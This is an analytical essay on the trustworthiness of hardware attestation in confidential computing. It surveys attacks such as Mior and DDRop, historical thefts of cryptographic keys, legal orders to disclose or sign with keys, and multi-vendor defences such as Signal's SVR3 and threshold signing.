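Mior achieves a similar result on AMD processors without an interposer. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes tests on an EPYC 9135, a current Zen 5 chip. The attacker must control the hypervisor, the server's BIOS (its start-up software) and a plug-in device such as a graphics card. At start-up, the Secure Processor fills in a table recording who may use each page of memory. The researchers diverted these writes to the graphics card. Start-up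 finished normally, but part of the real table stayed blank, which let the hypervisor change the table's protections.

In one test, the researchers switched on debugging in a confidential virtual machine, then read and altered its memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. In another, they copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, and the Secure Processor signed reports describing the harmless software. *Fabricked* (2026), by some of the same researchers, had already demonstrated forged reports using a related method, but Mior is a separate flaw.

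These attackers never learn the attestation key, so they have to keep the compromised machine running. As with malicious firmware, that one machine could still sign reports for ordinary servers elsewhere, although every report would identify the same chip.

Recovery is easier than after a key theft. AMD lists a firmware fix for Mior dated August 2026 and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. If AMD raises the security version, as Shen and Qin say it did after earlier attacks, verifiers can refuse reports from machines without the fix, and the attacker, who has no key, can't imitate an updated machine. DDRop will probably be harder to fix because it exploits a property of the memory encryption itself.

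| Attack | Target | Access needed | Cost and time | What the attacker gets | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Physical access and control of the host | Under $1,000; within 45 minutes | One machine's attestation key | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, DDR5 | Physical access and control of the host | Under $1,000; about 15 minutes | One machine's PCK | Out of scope |
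| BadFuse | AMD Milan | Control of the host and its firmware | No special equipment; one method needs 256 restarts | One chip's seed | No action necessary |
| DDRop | Intel TDX | Brief physical access and control of the host | $159 in parts; minutes to install | False reports from a real chip | Coordinated disclosure with Intel and AMD |
| Mior | AMD Zen 5 | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | A plug-in device such as a graphics card | False reports from a real chip | Firmware fixes from August 2026 |

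### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD say their products don't promise to prevent interposer attacks. Intel's 2025 statement on WireTap and Battering RAM says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel therefore declined to add the attacks to the public list of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the later attack of that name doesn't change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations.

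The vendors have a fair case. Intel stated the limits of its memory encryption in a 2021 paper, years before TEE.fail. Stronger encryption would have covered much less memory, and many customers mainly fear remote intruders or careless administrators, who can't insert a circuit board into a server. A large cloud company also protects its customers with guards and locked buildings, and an employee caught fitting an interposer would be in serious trouble.

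Still, Intel made the choice knowing about the threat. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, the paper Intel cites for those limits, considers an attacker who eavesdrops on, alters or replays the SGX data travelling between processors, and recommends encrypting that data with integrity protection. Intel accepted weaker protection for data in the memory modules, which attackers have since found easy to reach.

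The vendors' position also fits badly with what people want from a TEE. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that a TEE can keep the cloud provider from seeing what its customers compute, yet the provider has physical access to every machine it runs. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and orders from law enforcement as ways to get the brief physical access that DDRop needs. A customer who leaves physical attacks out of the threat model still has to trust the provider, though for less than without a TEE.

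In some deployments the machine's owner is the most likely attacker. Several blockchain networks let anyone join with a server at home if it presents a valid attestation. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join the test network of one, Secret Network, and received the secret used to derive the network's keys. They recommended that such networks stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted members. Flashbots, which develops the BuilderNet system that TEE.fail also targeted, says the attacks compromised no production systems. It is working on a way to admit only machines in approved data centres. Each machine would then need an operator's endorsement as well as the chip's signature.

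The same problem arises if an inspector uses attestation to check what a government or an AI company is running in its own data centre. The owner controls the building, can take as long as it likes and has no reason to report an attack on the chips. Excluding physical attacks would therefore leave out attacks by the owner, which the inspector is there to detect.

AMD's exclusion of physical attacks does not cover BadFuse and Mior, which need no physical access and so fall within the threat that AMD says SEV-SNP addresses. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and falls outside the company's threat model, but AMD still released mitigations for it in December 2025.

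Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the machines are physically protected. It suggests that owners show which machines they control by identifying the machines' certificates. This is sensible for customers who trust the owner, but it can't reassure others.

### One chip at a time

Each of these attacks gives the forger the identity of one machine. Extracting keys from 10,000 Intel servers at 15 minutes each would take about 104 days of continuous work and require access to every server. Someone who stole an intermediate certificate authority key could certify 10,000 nonexistent chips in an afternoon.

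This difference matters mainly when verifiers keep lists of the machines they expect. A forger who attacks chips then has to attack one in a listed machine, whereas someone with the vendor's records or signing keys could impersonate a listed machine in another country without going near it.

Secrets shared between chips weaken the one-chip limit. All Milan chips share the secret that protects their firmware decryption, so extracting it once exposes them all to MilanLaunchy. The VLEK that a cloud company's machines share may also weaken the limit. Each chip's own attestation key protects the VLEK during loading, so someone who extracted a Milan chip's seed might be able to decrypt the VLEK sent to it and then sign for the company's other Milan machines. Shen and Qin don't demonstrate this attack.

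Keeping the vendor's keys safe therefore does little to stop an owner from lying about its own machines, because the owner can attack the chips directly. It does much more to stop forgers who can't get into the building or who need to impersonate someone else's machines, because they have to target the vendor's keys instead.

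## Theft, leaks and legal orders: the record of those who keep keys

Nobody has publicly reported the misuse of an attestation root or intermediate key belonging to Intel, AMD or Nvidia, or the theft of a vendor's database of chip secrets. The nearest known incidents involved other keys. In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and leaked two of its code-signing certificates with their private keys. Criminals soon used them to sign malware, and Windows could still accept drivers signed this way even though both certificates had expired. In 2023 another gang published files stolen from the PC maker MSI, including private keys for signing the start-up firmware that Intel's Boot Guard feature checks. Intel said MSI had generated those keys itself.

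The clean record on attestation keys is weaker evidence than it seems. A forged report passes the same checks as a genuine one, so the victim has no reason to suspect it. AMD's certificate service publishes no list that outsiders could check for invented chips. A government with a stolen key would probably use it against only a few valuable targets.

Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a vendor's key has been misused, and that the public would hear about one such misuse in ten. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate only from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent. If the public would hear about nine in ten, the estimate should fall to about 9 per cent. The lack of public reports is therefore good evidence against criminals selling forged attestations widely, but weak evidence against misuse by a careful intelligence agency.

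Other companies have kept similar secrets, and some of their failures did become public.

| Case | Secret or key | What went wrong | Time until discovery | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemalto and other SIM suppliers | Keys of SIM cards | Spies intercepted files of keys | Nearly five years | No reliable figure |
| RSA SecurID | Seeds of login tokens | Intruders copied them | Caught in progress | $66 million |
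| DigiNotar | Signing keys for web certificates | Intruders used them | Seven weeks from first forgery to public exposure | Bankruptcy |
| Android phones | Attestation keys | Keys leaked | Varies | No reliable figure |
| PKfail | Test key for PC start-up checks | Manufacturers shipped it in products | Twelve years | Firmware updates for hundreds of models |
| ROCA | RSA keys in smart cards and TPMs | Infineon's software chose weak primes | About five years | New keys for about 750,000 Estonian cards, among others |
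| Estonian identity cards | Cardholders' private keys | The manufacturer generated some outside the chip | Several years | €2.2 million settlement, which also covered other disputes |

### SIM cards and login tokens

A SIM card contains a secret key, and the phone company keeps a copy so that its network can recognise the card. The card's manufacturer writes the key into the card and sends the phone company a file of keys for the whole batch. Some chip suppliers deliver seeds to device makers in much the same way.

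Documents from the NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden, published by The Intercept (2015), describe how the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, collected files of SIM card keys in 2010. Analysts searched the emails of people at phone companies and SIM manufacturers, who often sent keys with weak encryption or none. In one two-week trial, they obtained 85,000 keys from six email addresses. According to a slide about Gemalto, then the world's largest SIM manufacturer, GCHQ believed it had the company's "entire network".

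Gemalto learned of the operation from reporters almost five years later. After a week's investigation, Gemalto (2015) said it had detected two sophisticated intrusions in 2010 and that an operation by the two agencies had "probably happened". It maintained that the intruders had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen SIM keys in bulk. It also pointed out it had never sold cards to the Somali phone company whose 300,000 keys GCHQ had reported collecting.

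The documents are better evidence of theft from the SIM industry as a whole than of theft from Gemalto's own key systems. Gemalto's denial is not very strong either, since it rests largely on a quick search of old records that found nothing in the secure networks. Both accounts indicate that encrypting the files helped. GCHQ's automated system failed against Pakistani networks, and Gemalto confirmed that it had used its secure transfer system with those networks.

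Gemalto said stolen SIM keys would expose only calls on old 2G networks, but the cryptographer Matthew Green told The Intercept that spies would need the keys because 3G and 4G were harder to break in other ways. Stolen SIM keys can also decrypt calls recorded earlier, which a stolen attestation key cannot do.

The security company RSA kept the secret seeds for its SecurID login tokens, which display a new code every 60 seconds. Each token calculates the code from the time and its seed, and the customer's server repeats the calculation with its own copy of the seed. Anyone else with the seed can calculate the codes too.

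In March 2011 RSA found intruders in its network and announced that they had taken information about SecurID. RSA's chairman told a committee of the US Congress that the company had discovered the attack while it was in progress (Coviello, 2011, *Written Testimony*). But customers waited months for a clear account of their risk. The Register (2011) reported in June that RSA still refused to say whether the intruders had taken seeds, although some 40 million people used SecurID tokens.

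By then RSA had confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). RSA offered some customers new tokens. Its parent company, EMC, spent $66 million on replacements and monitoring, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *EMC spends $66 million to clean up RSA SecureID*. Ten years later, after their confidentiality agreements had expired, former RSA staff told Wired that the intruders had copied the seeds.

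A chipmaker that lost its database of fused secrets would have the same reasons to say little, and its customers could not protect themselves until it disclosed the loss. The damage would also be harder to repair, because replacing a server processor costs far more than mailing a new token.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority whose certificates browsers trusted worldwide. Intruders entered its outer network on 17 June 2011. On 1 July they reached the servers that issued certificates, and on 10 July they issued their first false one. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about. By the end of the month, it believed it had contained the problem.

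DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google's websites. Someone used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran until a user there posted the certificate publicly on 28 August. The user had seen a warning in Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the keys Google expected for its own sites. Other browsers had no such list and accepted the certificate.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes the security firm Fox-IT's investigation of the intrusion at DigiNotar, a certificate authority (CA). Investigators found 531 false certificates and could not rule out more. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in an HSM, which protected them from copying. But once staff had activated a key with a smartcard, an intruder who controlled the CA server could use the HSM to sign. Some servers produced revocation lists automatically, which suggests that their keys were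 active during the intrusion.

Investigators could not establish from the logs what had happened, because the servers stored them locally and the intruders had altered them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that a log without suspicious entries proved nothing. They also found that the software might have been able to issue a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a real one, differing only in the key. Nobody could therefore rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, even a genuine one.

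Investigators could estimate the number of victims because many browsers ask the CA whether a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's server had received such requests about the Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, cautions that some browsers don't send these requests and that attackers could have blocked or faked them. Forged attestations would probably leave even less evidence, because verifiers can use cached certificates.

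The Dutch government moved its websites to other certificate authorities because it couldn't rule out that false government certificates had been issued, as Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) explained. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy in September. Its owner had bought it for $12.9 million in January, and according to SecurityWeek its web certificates brought in less than €100,000 in the first half of the year. This small business could impersonate almost any website. Partly because of this case, browser makers later required public logs of web certificates.

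### Leaked Android keys

Android phones are the closest comparison, because the leaked keys are attestation keys. A phone can sign a statement that its operating system is unmodified and that an app's keys are in secure hardware. Banks and game companies use these statements to refuse modified phones. Manufacturers traditionally installed the signing key at the factory, with a certificate that chains to a Google root. To protect privacy, they put the same key into many phones, often 100,000 or more.

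People who want a modified phone to pass the checks trade leaked keys online. According to Google's Android Developers guide, *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, Google learns of leaks from social media, security researchers and its analysis of the attestations that phones produce. Google usually revokes a leaked key's certificate within several days of discovering the leak. The guide gives no figure for how many keys have leaked.

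Those few days start when the leak is discovered, which may be long after it happened. Google can find a key that hobbyists post in a forum, or one that suddenly appears on far more phones than it should. It would have much more trouble finding a key that one careful thief used occasionally. Revocation can also take longer when many phones share the key, because every legitimate phone that uses it will fail the check too.

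Google has responded by no longer installing attestation keys at the factory in phones that launch with Android 16. These phones use Remote Key Provisioning, in which the phone generates its own keys and Google's servers certify them for short periods. Android Developers says this prevents leaks of factory keys and allows Google to revoke a single phone. Older phones keep their factory keys, and Google still advises verifiers to accept many of these keys after their certificates expire.

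### A test key in finished products

PKfail began with a test key that American Megatrends included in the start-up firmware it supplies to PC manufacturers. It was a test version of the platform key, the top key in Secure Boot, which stops a PC from starting unapproved software. Whoever holds the private half of the platform key can change which software is approved. Manufacturers were supposed to replace the test key, whose certificate contained the words "DO NOT TRUST", with their own.

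Many manufacturers shipped it anyway. Binarly, a firmware security company, announced in July 2024 that it had found such keys in hundreds of models from companies including Dell, HP, Lenovo and Intel, with the oldest firmware dating from 2012. The private half of one key, protected by a four-character password, had appeared in a public code repository.

The private key passed through so many companies that one of them eventually published it, so nobody had to break into an HSM to get it. The manufacturers missed a written warning in their security checks for twelve years. A verifier that relies on a factory's written policies assumes that the factory follows them.

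### Keys that were bad from the start

Infineon, a German chipmaker, supplied a software library that let smart cards and TPMs generate their own RSA keys. Nobody outside the chip needed to see the private key. But the library took a shortcut to find large primes quickly on a slow chip. It considered only numbers of this form:

prime = *k* × *M* + remainder of (65,537 to the power *a*) ÷ *M*

Here *M* is the product of many small primes, and only *k* and *a* are random, which leaves far too few possible primes. In October 2017 researchers led from Masaryk University in Brno published ROCA, an attack that calculates the private key from the public one. They estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost less than $100, and a 2,048-bit key between $20,000 and $40,000.

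The weak keys are easy to recognise. *M* is a multiple of 11, and 65,537 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11, so every power of it leaves either 10 or 1. Both primes therefore leave 10 or 1, and so does the public key, which is their product. A normal RSA key can leave any remainder from 1 to 10. Repeating the test with other small primes identifies a weak key with near certainty.

Infineon's library had been in use since at least 2012, and many products that contained it had passed formal security certification. Estonia had to suspend the certificates of about 750,000 national identity cards until their holders could update them, because one mistake in an on-chip key generator had exposed the keys of every card that used it.

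Some other Estonian cards had a different flaw. Arnis Parsovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, searched the country's public directory of certificates and found different people with the same public key. Each could sign legally binding documents as the other. The rules required each chip to generate its own key. Two chips doing this with proper randomness would practically never produce the same key, so the manufacturer must have generated keys outside the chips and loaded copies into more than one card.

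The manufacturer was Gemalto, the company in the SIM case. Estonia sought €152 million from it over several alleged breaches of contract and settled for €2.2 million in 2021. Parsovs could find the duplicates because Estonia published its certificates, but outsiders can't search AMD's certificates in the same way.

### Orders to hand over a key

A government with authority over a vendor may be able to demand keys instead of stealing them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that the US government could compel Intel or AMD to disclose the keys of individual processors with a national security letter, a demand for records that can forbid the recipient to reveal that it was made. The government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. A second secret demand could force the cloud company to help redirect a customer's connection to a fake machine,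 and the government could then sign a convincing report for that machine with the disclosed keys.

The author calls the argument about vendors speculative, and national security letters do not support it. The main statute lets the FBI demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records from a communications company. Related statutes cover financial and credit records. None of these statutes covers a chip's secret keys or could make a vendor sign anything. The letters can require secrecy, although a recipient can ask a court to review that requirement.

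In 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, to hand over the private key that protected all its customers' connections, although investigators wanted only one customer's data. The owner first supplied the key as eleven pages of tiny print. He handed over a usable copy after the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, then closed the service. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014 but didn't decide whether the law allowed such an order, because the owner had not raised his objections in time.

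Foreign intelligence law may reach further. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the government direct communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. In 2024 Congress extended it to other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores messages. That description fits a cloud company much better than the company that sold it processors years ago. The court that oversees these programmes works mostly in secret, so outsiders can't be sure how broadly it has interpreted the wording.

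British law lets police and intelligence agencies require people to disclose encryption keys, with an unusual exception for keys that are meant only for electronic signatures and have never been used for anything else. An attestation key would probably qualify. The fused secret from which it is derived might not, if the chip also uses that secret to derive encryption keys.

### Orders to sign

Ordering a vendor to certify a fake chip is legally more doubtful than ordering it to disclose something it already has. The best-known test came in February 2016, when a US judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple would have had to write software that removed the limit on passcode guesses and sign it, because iPhones reject system software without Apple's signature. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders to help carry out their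 other decisions.

Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the case in March after someone else unlocked the phone. A judge in New York had meanwhile refused a similar request in another case. No higher court settled the question. A chipmaker would probably have a stronger objection than Apple did, because a certificate for a nonexistent chip is a false statement that other people rely on.

Other countries have laws that look broader as written. Australia's 2018 Assistance and Access Act can require technical help from many kinds of technology company, including makers of components for communications equipment. It forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness", but the government could argue that one false certificate, used against one suspect, was not systemic. British ministers can order communications companies to maintain the ability to remove encryption they have applied. CPO Magazine's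 *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that Apple received a secret British demand for access to encrypted cloud storage in 2025 and withdrew the feature from Britain instead of complying. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with intelligence work. No public case shows any of these laws being used to obtain a false attestation certificate.

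Vendors have a reason to keep fewer secrets, because a government can demand any chip secret a vendor has on record and forge that chip's signature itself. If the vendor has destroyed its records, the government must obtain the CA key or force the vendor to sign with it. The CA key is much harder to demand, because disclosing it would endanger every customer and a properly configured HSM won't release it.

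### Whether exposure would ruin a vendor

People often reply that no chipmaker would take the risk. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, an engineer who worked on confidential computing at Google, making a similar argument about cloud companies. She argues that ordering staff to steal from customers would make no business sense because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". The post adds that this depends on a country's legal and business conditions.

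Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell to governments and companies all over the world, and they could lose many customers by forging reports for one. This is a persuasive reason to think they won't cheat voluntarily. It offers much less reassurance about theft, since a company can't be deterred from something it doesn't know about. A legal order also weakens the deterrent, because refusing may bring immediate fines, while exposure is uncertain and the company can later say that it had no choice.

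Exposure has not always destroyed companies either. DigiNotar collapsed, but its customers could switch to hundreds of other certificate authorities within weeks. RSA survived both the loss of its seeds and a 2013 Reuters report that it had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make a flawed random number generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening any product. Gemalto stayed in business until the French company Thales bought it in 2019 for €4.8 billion. A cloud company that stopped trusting Intel would have few alternatives. Moving to AMD would take years and replace one American chipmaker with another.

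Crypto AG is the hardest case to reconcile with the reputation argument. This Swiss company sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it and weakened many of its products. It stayed in business even after Iran arrested one of its salesmen in 1992 on suspicion of spying. Journalists published the full story in 2020, 50 years after the agencies bought the company. By then the owners had collected decades of intelligence, which mattered more to them than profit.

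### China's questions about the H20

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and remotely disabled, and it demanded that the company explain and provide documents. CPO Magazine noted that no public evidence supported the accusation. But the regulator had some reason to ask, because a bill introduced in Congress that May, the Chip Security Act, would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips.

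In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, Reber, flatly denied that the company's GPUs have any of these features. He wrote that they shouldn't have them either, because building them in would be a gift to hackers. He seemed to be addressing Washington as much as Beijing, since he also argued against proposals to make kill switches compulsory.

His main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls. Each chip contained its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. The chip attached a data field to every call to identify which key investigators needed. Only a 16-bit checksum protected this field, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could try about 65,536 values to find a fake field that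 passed the check. The government abandoned the project in 1996, after few people had bought the chips.

Reber objects to the Clipper chip because it created a central point of failure. A vendor's database of chip secrets would create one too, but it is not known whether Nvidia keeps such a database. Reber's denial concerns features inside the chip. Even if it is true, anyone who controlled Nvidia's certificate authority could forge an attestation without such features, by certifying a GPU that doesn't exist.

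## Requiring signatures from several independent parties

If a verifier insisted on signatures from several companies, a forger would have to steal or demand a key from each. Engineers can add keys in four ways:

- Chips from different vendors run the same program on the same input. The verifier checks every chip's report and compares the results.
- The owner of a secret splits it between TEEs from different vendors, so that several must cooperate to use it.
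- A vendor divides its CA key between several organisations, which must cooperate to sign each certificate. Cryptographers call this threshold signing.
- The company that runs the data centre signs an operator endorsement, a statement that a particular chip is in its physical possession. The verifier requires this as well as the vendor's certificate.

How much any of these helps depends largely on whether one event could expose several keys together.

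### Multiplying the risks

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that someone compromises a given vendor's root in the next year. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. If each of *n* roots has the same chance *p*, and the failures are independent, the chance that a forger can use all of them is:

chance = *p*^*n*

For three roots, this is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or about 0.01 per cent.

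Real vendors have things in common, such as suppliers and signature algorithms. Let *c* be the chance that a single cause exposes all the roots. The formula becomes:

chance = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*^*n*

If *c* is 1 per cent, the chance of forgery is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 1 per cent, which is about 80 times what it would be without the shared risk. Adding a fourth vendor would hardly help, because almost all the risk comes from the shared cause.

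The verifier must also require every signature. Many verification services support several vendors so that customers can use whichever machine is available. If a service accepts a report from any one of three vendors, an attacker needs to forge only one vendor's signature. With an independent 5 per cent chance of forging each, the chance of forging at least one is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14 per cent.

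| Vendors | Forger needs every key | The same, with a 1% shared cause | Forger needs any one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% | 22.6% |

The probabilities multiply in the same way when some roots are riskier than others. If the suspected forger controls one of the keys, that key's probability is 100 per cent, and multiplying by it changes nothing. A customer who suspects a cloud company therefore gains no protection from that company's signature.

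### Results and secrets behave differently

Running the same calculation on three vendors' chips protects the result well. If at least one machine gives the correct result, a false result from the others won't match it, and the verifier will know that something is wrong, but not which result is correct. However, the work has to be done three times. Different processors can also round numbers slightly differently, particularly when running AI models, so the verifier has to allow small discrepancies, and a cheat might be able to hide something within them.

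Copying a secret to TEEs from several vendors increases risk instead of reducing it. Suppose an AI company puts the decryption key for its model in TEEs from three vendors, so that its service keeps running if one fails. An attacker who can forge a report for any of the three can obtain the key. Copying the key therefore raises the company's exposure from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the same asymmetry for operators, where each additional operator makes results more trustworthy but, if it holds a secret, also adds a place to steal it.

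The remedy is to give each TEE only a share of the secret. Suppose the secret is 37 and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101. The owner picks two random shares, 58 and 12, and sets the third to 68, because 58 + 12 + 68 is 138, which leaves a remainder of 37. Someone who steals 58 and 12 learns nothing about the secret, because the third share could be any number from 0 to 100, and so could the secret.

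If one TEE collects all the shares to use the secret, it becomes a single target again. The TEEs can avoid this by computing jointly on their shares (multi-party computation), but this takes more time and network traffic. It is practical for a small job such as recovering a key, but much less so for running a large AI model.

### Signal's key recovery across three clouds

The messaging app Signal built a system of this kind. People who lose their phones also lose their encryption keys, so Signal lets them recover a key with a short PIN. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, so a server has to limit the number of guesses. Signal runs that server in a TEE so that its own staff can't remove the limit. But if Signal used only one type of TEE, a failure by its vendor could expose millions of users.

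*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3), which split key recovery across Intel SGX on Microsoft Azure, AMD SEV-SNP on Google Cloud and Nitro Enclaves on AWS. Each cloud ran a cluster of servers that held its own secret number for each user. The phone checked every cluster's attestation against measurements built into the app, then disguised the PIN mathematically and sent it to all three. Each cluster combined the disguised PIN with its secret number and returned the result. The phone needed all three results to recover the key. The clusters never learned the PIN or whether a guess was right, and they deleted their secret numbers for a user after a fixed number of attempts.

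An attacker who had taken over two clusters would still have to send every guess to the third, which counted them. The general limit is:

guesses = *n* × *u* ÷ (*t* + 1), rounded down

Here *n* is the number of clusters, *u* is the number of attempts each allows, and *t* is the number that can fail without exposing the key. Signal chose *n* = 3 and *t* = 2, so an attacker gets *u* guesses. If two answers had been enough, *t* would have been 1, and with *u* = 10 an attacker could have made 15 guesses instead of 10 by spreading them over different pairs of clusters.

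Requiring all three answers also means that nobody can recover a key if one cloud fails. Signal accepts this, and writes in the notes accompanying its code that it would "happily discard every secret in the system rather than expose one". Few people would lose anything, because phones keep their own copy of the key and can make a new backup. The exceptions would be people who lost their phones before a new backup was made.

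On a test system for 10 million users, Connell and colleagues measured an average of 365 milliseconds to store a key and almost the same to recover one. Checking the three attestations took about 30 per cent of that time. The servers were cheap, at $2,110 a month, or a quarter of a cent per user per year.

A forged report would have been more useful against this system than against an ordinary chat service. When a new server joined a cluster, an existing server checked its attestation and then sent it the cluster's whole database. Someone with a stolen Intel key and enough access to add servers could have collected Intel's part of every user's secret without waiting for anyone to connect. They would still have needed the AMD and AWS parts to guess PINs without limit.

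Connell and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker could exploit all three types of TEE at the same time, because operators would notice a flaw and replace the affected servers. This assumption is fair for software flaws but weaker for stolen vendor keys, since a thief can secretly keep one for years while pursuing the others. If each vendor's root key has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised each year, the chance over five years is about 23 per cent for each key and about 1.2 per cent for all three, more than 90 times the one-year figure for all three. Vendors could reduce this risk by replacing their keys regularly, even when they know of no theft.

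Signal was still deploying the full system when Connell and colleagues published their paper, but later abandoned it. *File libsignal.changes of Package libsignal* (Pitrus, 2026), a changelog for the openSUSE version of Signal's software library, lists SVR3's removal from the apps' interfaces in January 2025 and its complete removal that April. The changelog doesn't include a reason. Signal kept updating SVR3's predecessor, SVR2, which relies on SGX alone, and released a new production version in February 2026. The server bill can hardly have been the problem, but it doesn't include the engineers needed to maintain one service on three clouds with three kinds of attestation.

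### Dividing a signing key

Threshold signing applies the same idea to the keys that certify chips. AMD's root and intermediate keys are RSA keys, which are easy to divide. The small RSA key in the earlier example had the modulus 3,233 and the private exponent 2,753. Two companies could split that exponent, with one holding 2,000 and the other holding 753.

To sign a message whose hash is 65, each company raises 65 to the power of its own share, divides by 3,233 and keeps the remainder. The first gets 1,477 and the second gets 552. Multiplying these gives 815,304, which leaves a remainder of 588 when divided by 3,233, the same signature the whole key gave. Verifiers can't tell that two companies made it, so a chipmaker could divide its CA key without changing any chips, certificates or apps.

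Practical schemes can also let any two of three holders sign, so the CA keeps working if one is offline. With the earlier figures, this raises the forger's chance from about 0.01 per cent to about 0.7 per cent, still much lower than 5 per cent.

Splitting an existing key doesn't destroy copies that someone made earlier. To rule those out, the holders have to generate the key jointly, so that it never exists in one place. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues did this in *A Touch of Evil* (2017), using chips they assumed might contain hidden backdoors. Their prototype, Myst, is a hardware security module made from 120 tamper-resistant smart-card chips.

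A group of Myst's chips creates a key in these steps:

1. Each chip picks a random private share and calculates a matching public value.
2. Each chip sends the others a hash of its public value.
3. When every chip has all the hashes, the chips reveal their public values and check them against the hashes.
4. They combine the public values into the group's public key. The private key is the sum of the private shares, but no chip ever calculates it.

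The hashes commit each chip to its public value before it sees the others' values. Without them, a malicious chip could choose its value last. Suppose public values were ordinary numbers and the honest chips' values added up to 60. A malicious chip that knew the private key for 45 could announce −15. The group's public key would then be 45, and the malicious chip could sign alone.

To sign, each chip uses its share of the key to produce a partial signature, and the partial signatures combine into one ordinary signature. Mavroudis and colleagues report that this division added less than 1 per cent to the computing time for signing and for decryption. Even if every chip in a group has a backdoor, the key stays secret unless the same attacker controls all of them.

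Their estimate of reliability is the earlier formula turned round. With *k* chips, the chance that the group is secure is:

chance = 1 − (chance that one chip is bad)^*k*

Each extra chip adds about the same cost but multiplies the protection if the chips come from separate supply chains. The person who assembles the device has to choose the chips well and trust the software they run. Chips of the same model would mostly share the same flaws. Two of Myst's designers, Petr Svenda and Dusan Klinec, knew this well, having helped discover the ROCA flaw in Infineon's chips that same year.

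Dividing a CA key protects it from thieves, but the co-signers also need a way to judge what they are signing. A certificate request contains a public key and some identifying numbers, none of which shows an outside organisation that the chip exists. A co-signer who approves everything the vendor submits gives no protection against a vendor that submits false requests, whether by choice or under government order. To reject requests for invented chips, co-signers would need their own evidence from the factory, such as the identifiers that OpenTitan's process records during wafer testing.

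Threshold signing of certificates also does not address the risk from a database of fused secrets, because a forger who has a real chip's secret already has a certificate for it.

### When one developer controls every machine

A company could split a secret between three clouds and still have a single weak point within the company itself. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes a developer who rents a virtual machine from each cloud and has the passwords for all of them. Anyone who steals those passwords can collect every share of the secret.

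Handing the machines to separate organisations solves this but takes a lot of coordination. Meta offered advertisers a joint calculation that measured their campaigns without either side seeing the other's data, and setting up each new advertiser initially took months. Two organisations that run a system jointly also have to test and debug it without a common release process.

Dauterman and colleagues propose using different types of TEE instead, so that the developer can rent all the machines without being able to look inside them. Each TEE keeps a history of the code it has run, and users can compare the histories. The developer can also keep one share on its own ordinary machine. If the developer is honest, that share stays safe even if every chipmaker's attestation fails.

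Their prototype held a share of a signing key. Producing a partial signature took 10.2 milliseconds normally, 14.9 in a software sandbox that allows safe updates, and 15.8 with the sandbox inside an AWS Nitro Enclave, so the TEE itself added little. They ran all the tests on one AWS server, so the figures don't include the overhead of making several vendors' TEEs work together.

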